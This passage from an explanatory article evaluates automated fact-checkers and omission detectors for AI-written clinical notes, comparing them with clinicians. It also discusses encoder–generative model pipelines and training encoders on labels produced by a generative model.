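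Chung and colleagues suggest that the checker is better than the average clinician, because two clinicians agreed with each other less often than the checker agreed with the majority. This comparison favours the checker. A majority vote removes many individual mistakes, so a clinician would also agree with it more often than with a single colleague. If nearly all disagreements were two against one, a clinician's own agreement with the majority follows from the published figures:

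| AI-written summaries | Sentences | Single-fact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Checker and majority | 92.7% | 88.8% |
| One clinician and another | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| One clinician and the majority (estimate) | about 92% | about 94% |

The estimate slightly overstates how well the clinicians did, because each clinician's own vote counted toward the majority they were judged against. Even so, the checker seems to be about as good as a clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on single-fact claims.

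Agreement was high partly because few statements were wrong. In the summary with the breathing machine, the checker labelled 27 of 30 statements "supported", so if those labels were right, a checker that approved everything would have scored 90%. The clinicians agreed much less about errors. When at least one of them labelled a single-fact claim from an AI summary "not supported", average agreement was 34%, roughly what results when one clinician disagrees with the other two.

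Splitting the text can introduce errors too. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out. The model turned this into the claim that a heart ultrasound had ruled out an infection around the eye, which that test cannot do.

The checker also treats the patient's record as true. If an old note wrongly lists a diagnosis, the checker will support a summary that repeats it. If a doctor adds something the patient has just said, the checker flags it because it is not in the record yet. Agreement on summaries written by doctors was only about 79%, even after Chung and colleagues merged the two negative labels. Those doctors often knew things that were missing from the notes in the test.

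The notes came from a single Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, mainly from intensive care. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) warn in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, the dataset accompanying the published paper, that performance may differ in a complete record.

A checker can also trigger corrections. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that splits a medical answer into facts and checks each one against newly retrieved text. It rewrites any that fail and repeats the process up to three times. The system can only correct errors that the checker detects, and a rewrite can introduce new ones. For a clinical note, deleting a failed statement or showing it to the doctor may be safer than rewriting it.

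### Checking for omissions

A claim checker examines only the statements in the output, so it cannot detect a missing fact. LLM judges are also poor at detecting omissions, but the companion paper found that they do better when they first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Checking whether the note records a penicillin allergy, for example, is much easier than checking whether anything is missing.

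Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this remedy. One checks each fact separately. The other does everything in a single prompt, which an automatic optimiser developed by rewriting earlier prompts. The table also gives the best result from the judges that scored the note as a whole, with false alarms limited to 10%.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it wrongly flagged |
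|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt costs about a tenth as much per note, at least when each consultation has only one note. The separate checks identify the missing fact and rate its importance, so a doctor can act on a warning more quickly.

Suppose a hospital used these methods on 1,000 notes, of which 154 had an omission, the rate Fox and colleagues found in their study of three scribes. The single prompt would flag about 57 of the 154 and raise 52 false alarms. The separate checks would flag 38 and raise 23 false alarms. About 100 notes with an omission would get no warning from either method.

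Results on real notes could differ from this calculation, because the omissions in the test were planted. When Fox and colleagues tried both methods on notes from the scribes, the thresholds from the test no longer worked and they had to set new ones. Both methods also did poorly when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. If a penicillin allergy is absent from the allergy list but appears in the plan, a doctor who looks only at the list will miss it.

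Human reviewers also miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and caught omissions about as often as false statements. The task was different, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a check that finds 37% of omissions may still usefully add to a doctor's review.

### Combining the two kinds of model

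Hospitals do not have to choose only one kind of model. An encoder can extract the facts and a generative model can turn them into prose. For the invented note, the generative model would receive a list like this instead of the note:

- chest pain: absent
- heart attack: someone other than the patient
- metoprolol 25 mg: stopped
- bisoprolol 2.5 mg: started

The text is then easy to check, because a program or a person can compare it with four short lines. However, any error in the list passes into the text. If the encoder labels metoprolol as current, the summary will state this fluently and still match the list. The list also loses detail. Its label for other people does not specify who had the heart attack or at what age, so the generative model would have to leave out the father or guess. It could still add a reason for the change of drug.

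Evidence on this design is mostly indirect. The letters to insurers are a similar case, because the models wrote them from facts that someone else had prepared. But in the study by Asgari and colleagues, listing the facts first gave one of the worst results. GPT-4 made that list itself, so an encoder's list might have worked better. Still, listing the facts first is clearly not enough to keep a model to its source.

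The other combination uses the generative model only during training. The model labels a few thousand notes, people check a sample, and the hospital fine-tunes an encoder on the result. Training on automatic labels is called weak supervision, and developers used hand-written rules for it before they had generative models. At the price de Almeida and colleagues measured for GPT-5 at medium effort, labelling 5,000 notes would cost about $420, a small fraction of the cost of running GPT-5 on every note. The finished encoder also chooses only from a closed set of labels, even if the generative model invented details while labelling.

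An encoder trained on a generative model's labels learns the model's mistakes too, and consistent mistakes do the most harm. If the model only occasionally misreads a relative's illness as the patient's, the correct examples may outweigh the wrong ones, but if it does so every time, the encoder will learn to do the same.

Kim and colleagues tested how much labelling errors matter, although the model they trained on the extracted scores was generative. They deliberately corrupted the scores in up to 70% of a sample of 1,000 training examples. The model predicted dementia almost as well with the added errors (AUROC 0.790) as without them (0.795).

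That tolerance probably would not carry over to an encoder. Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model made eight attempts at each example and learned from the differences between their rewards. If all eight attempts missed a corrupted score, they earned the same reward and the example had no effect. An encoder's cross-entropy loss treats every label as correct, so corrupted labels would still affect training. The added errors were also mostly implausible values, whereas a generative model's own mistakes tend to be plausible.

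A hospital that trains an encoder on a generative model's labels still needs some notes that people have labelled from scratch to test the encoder. If it were tested against the generative model's labels, an encoder that had copied every mistake would get a perfect score.
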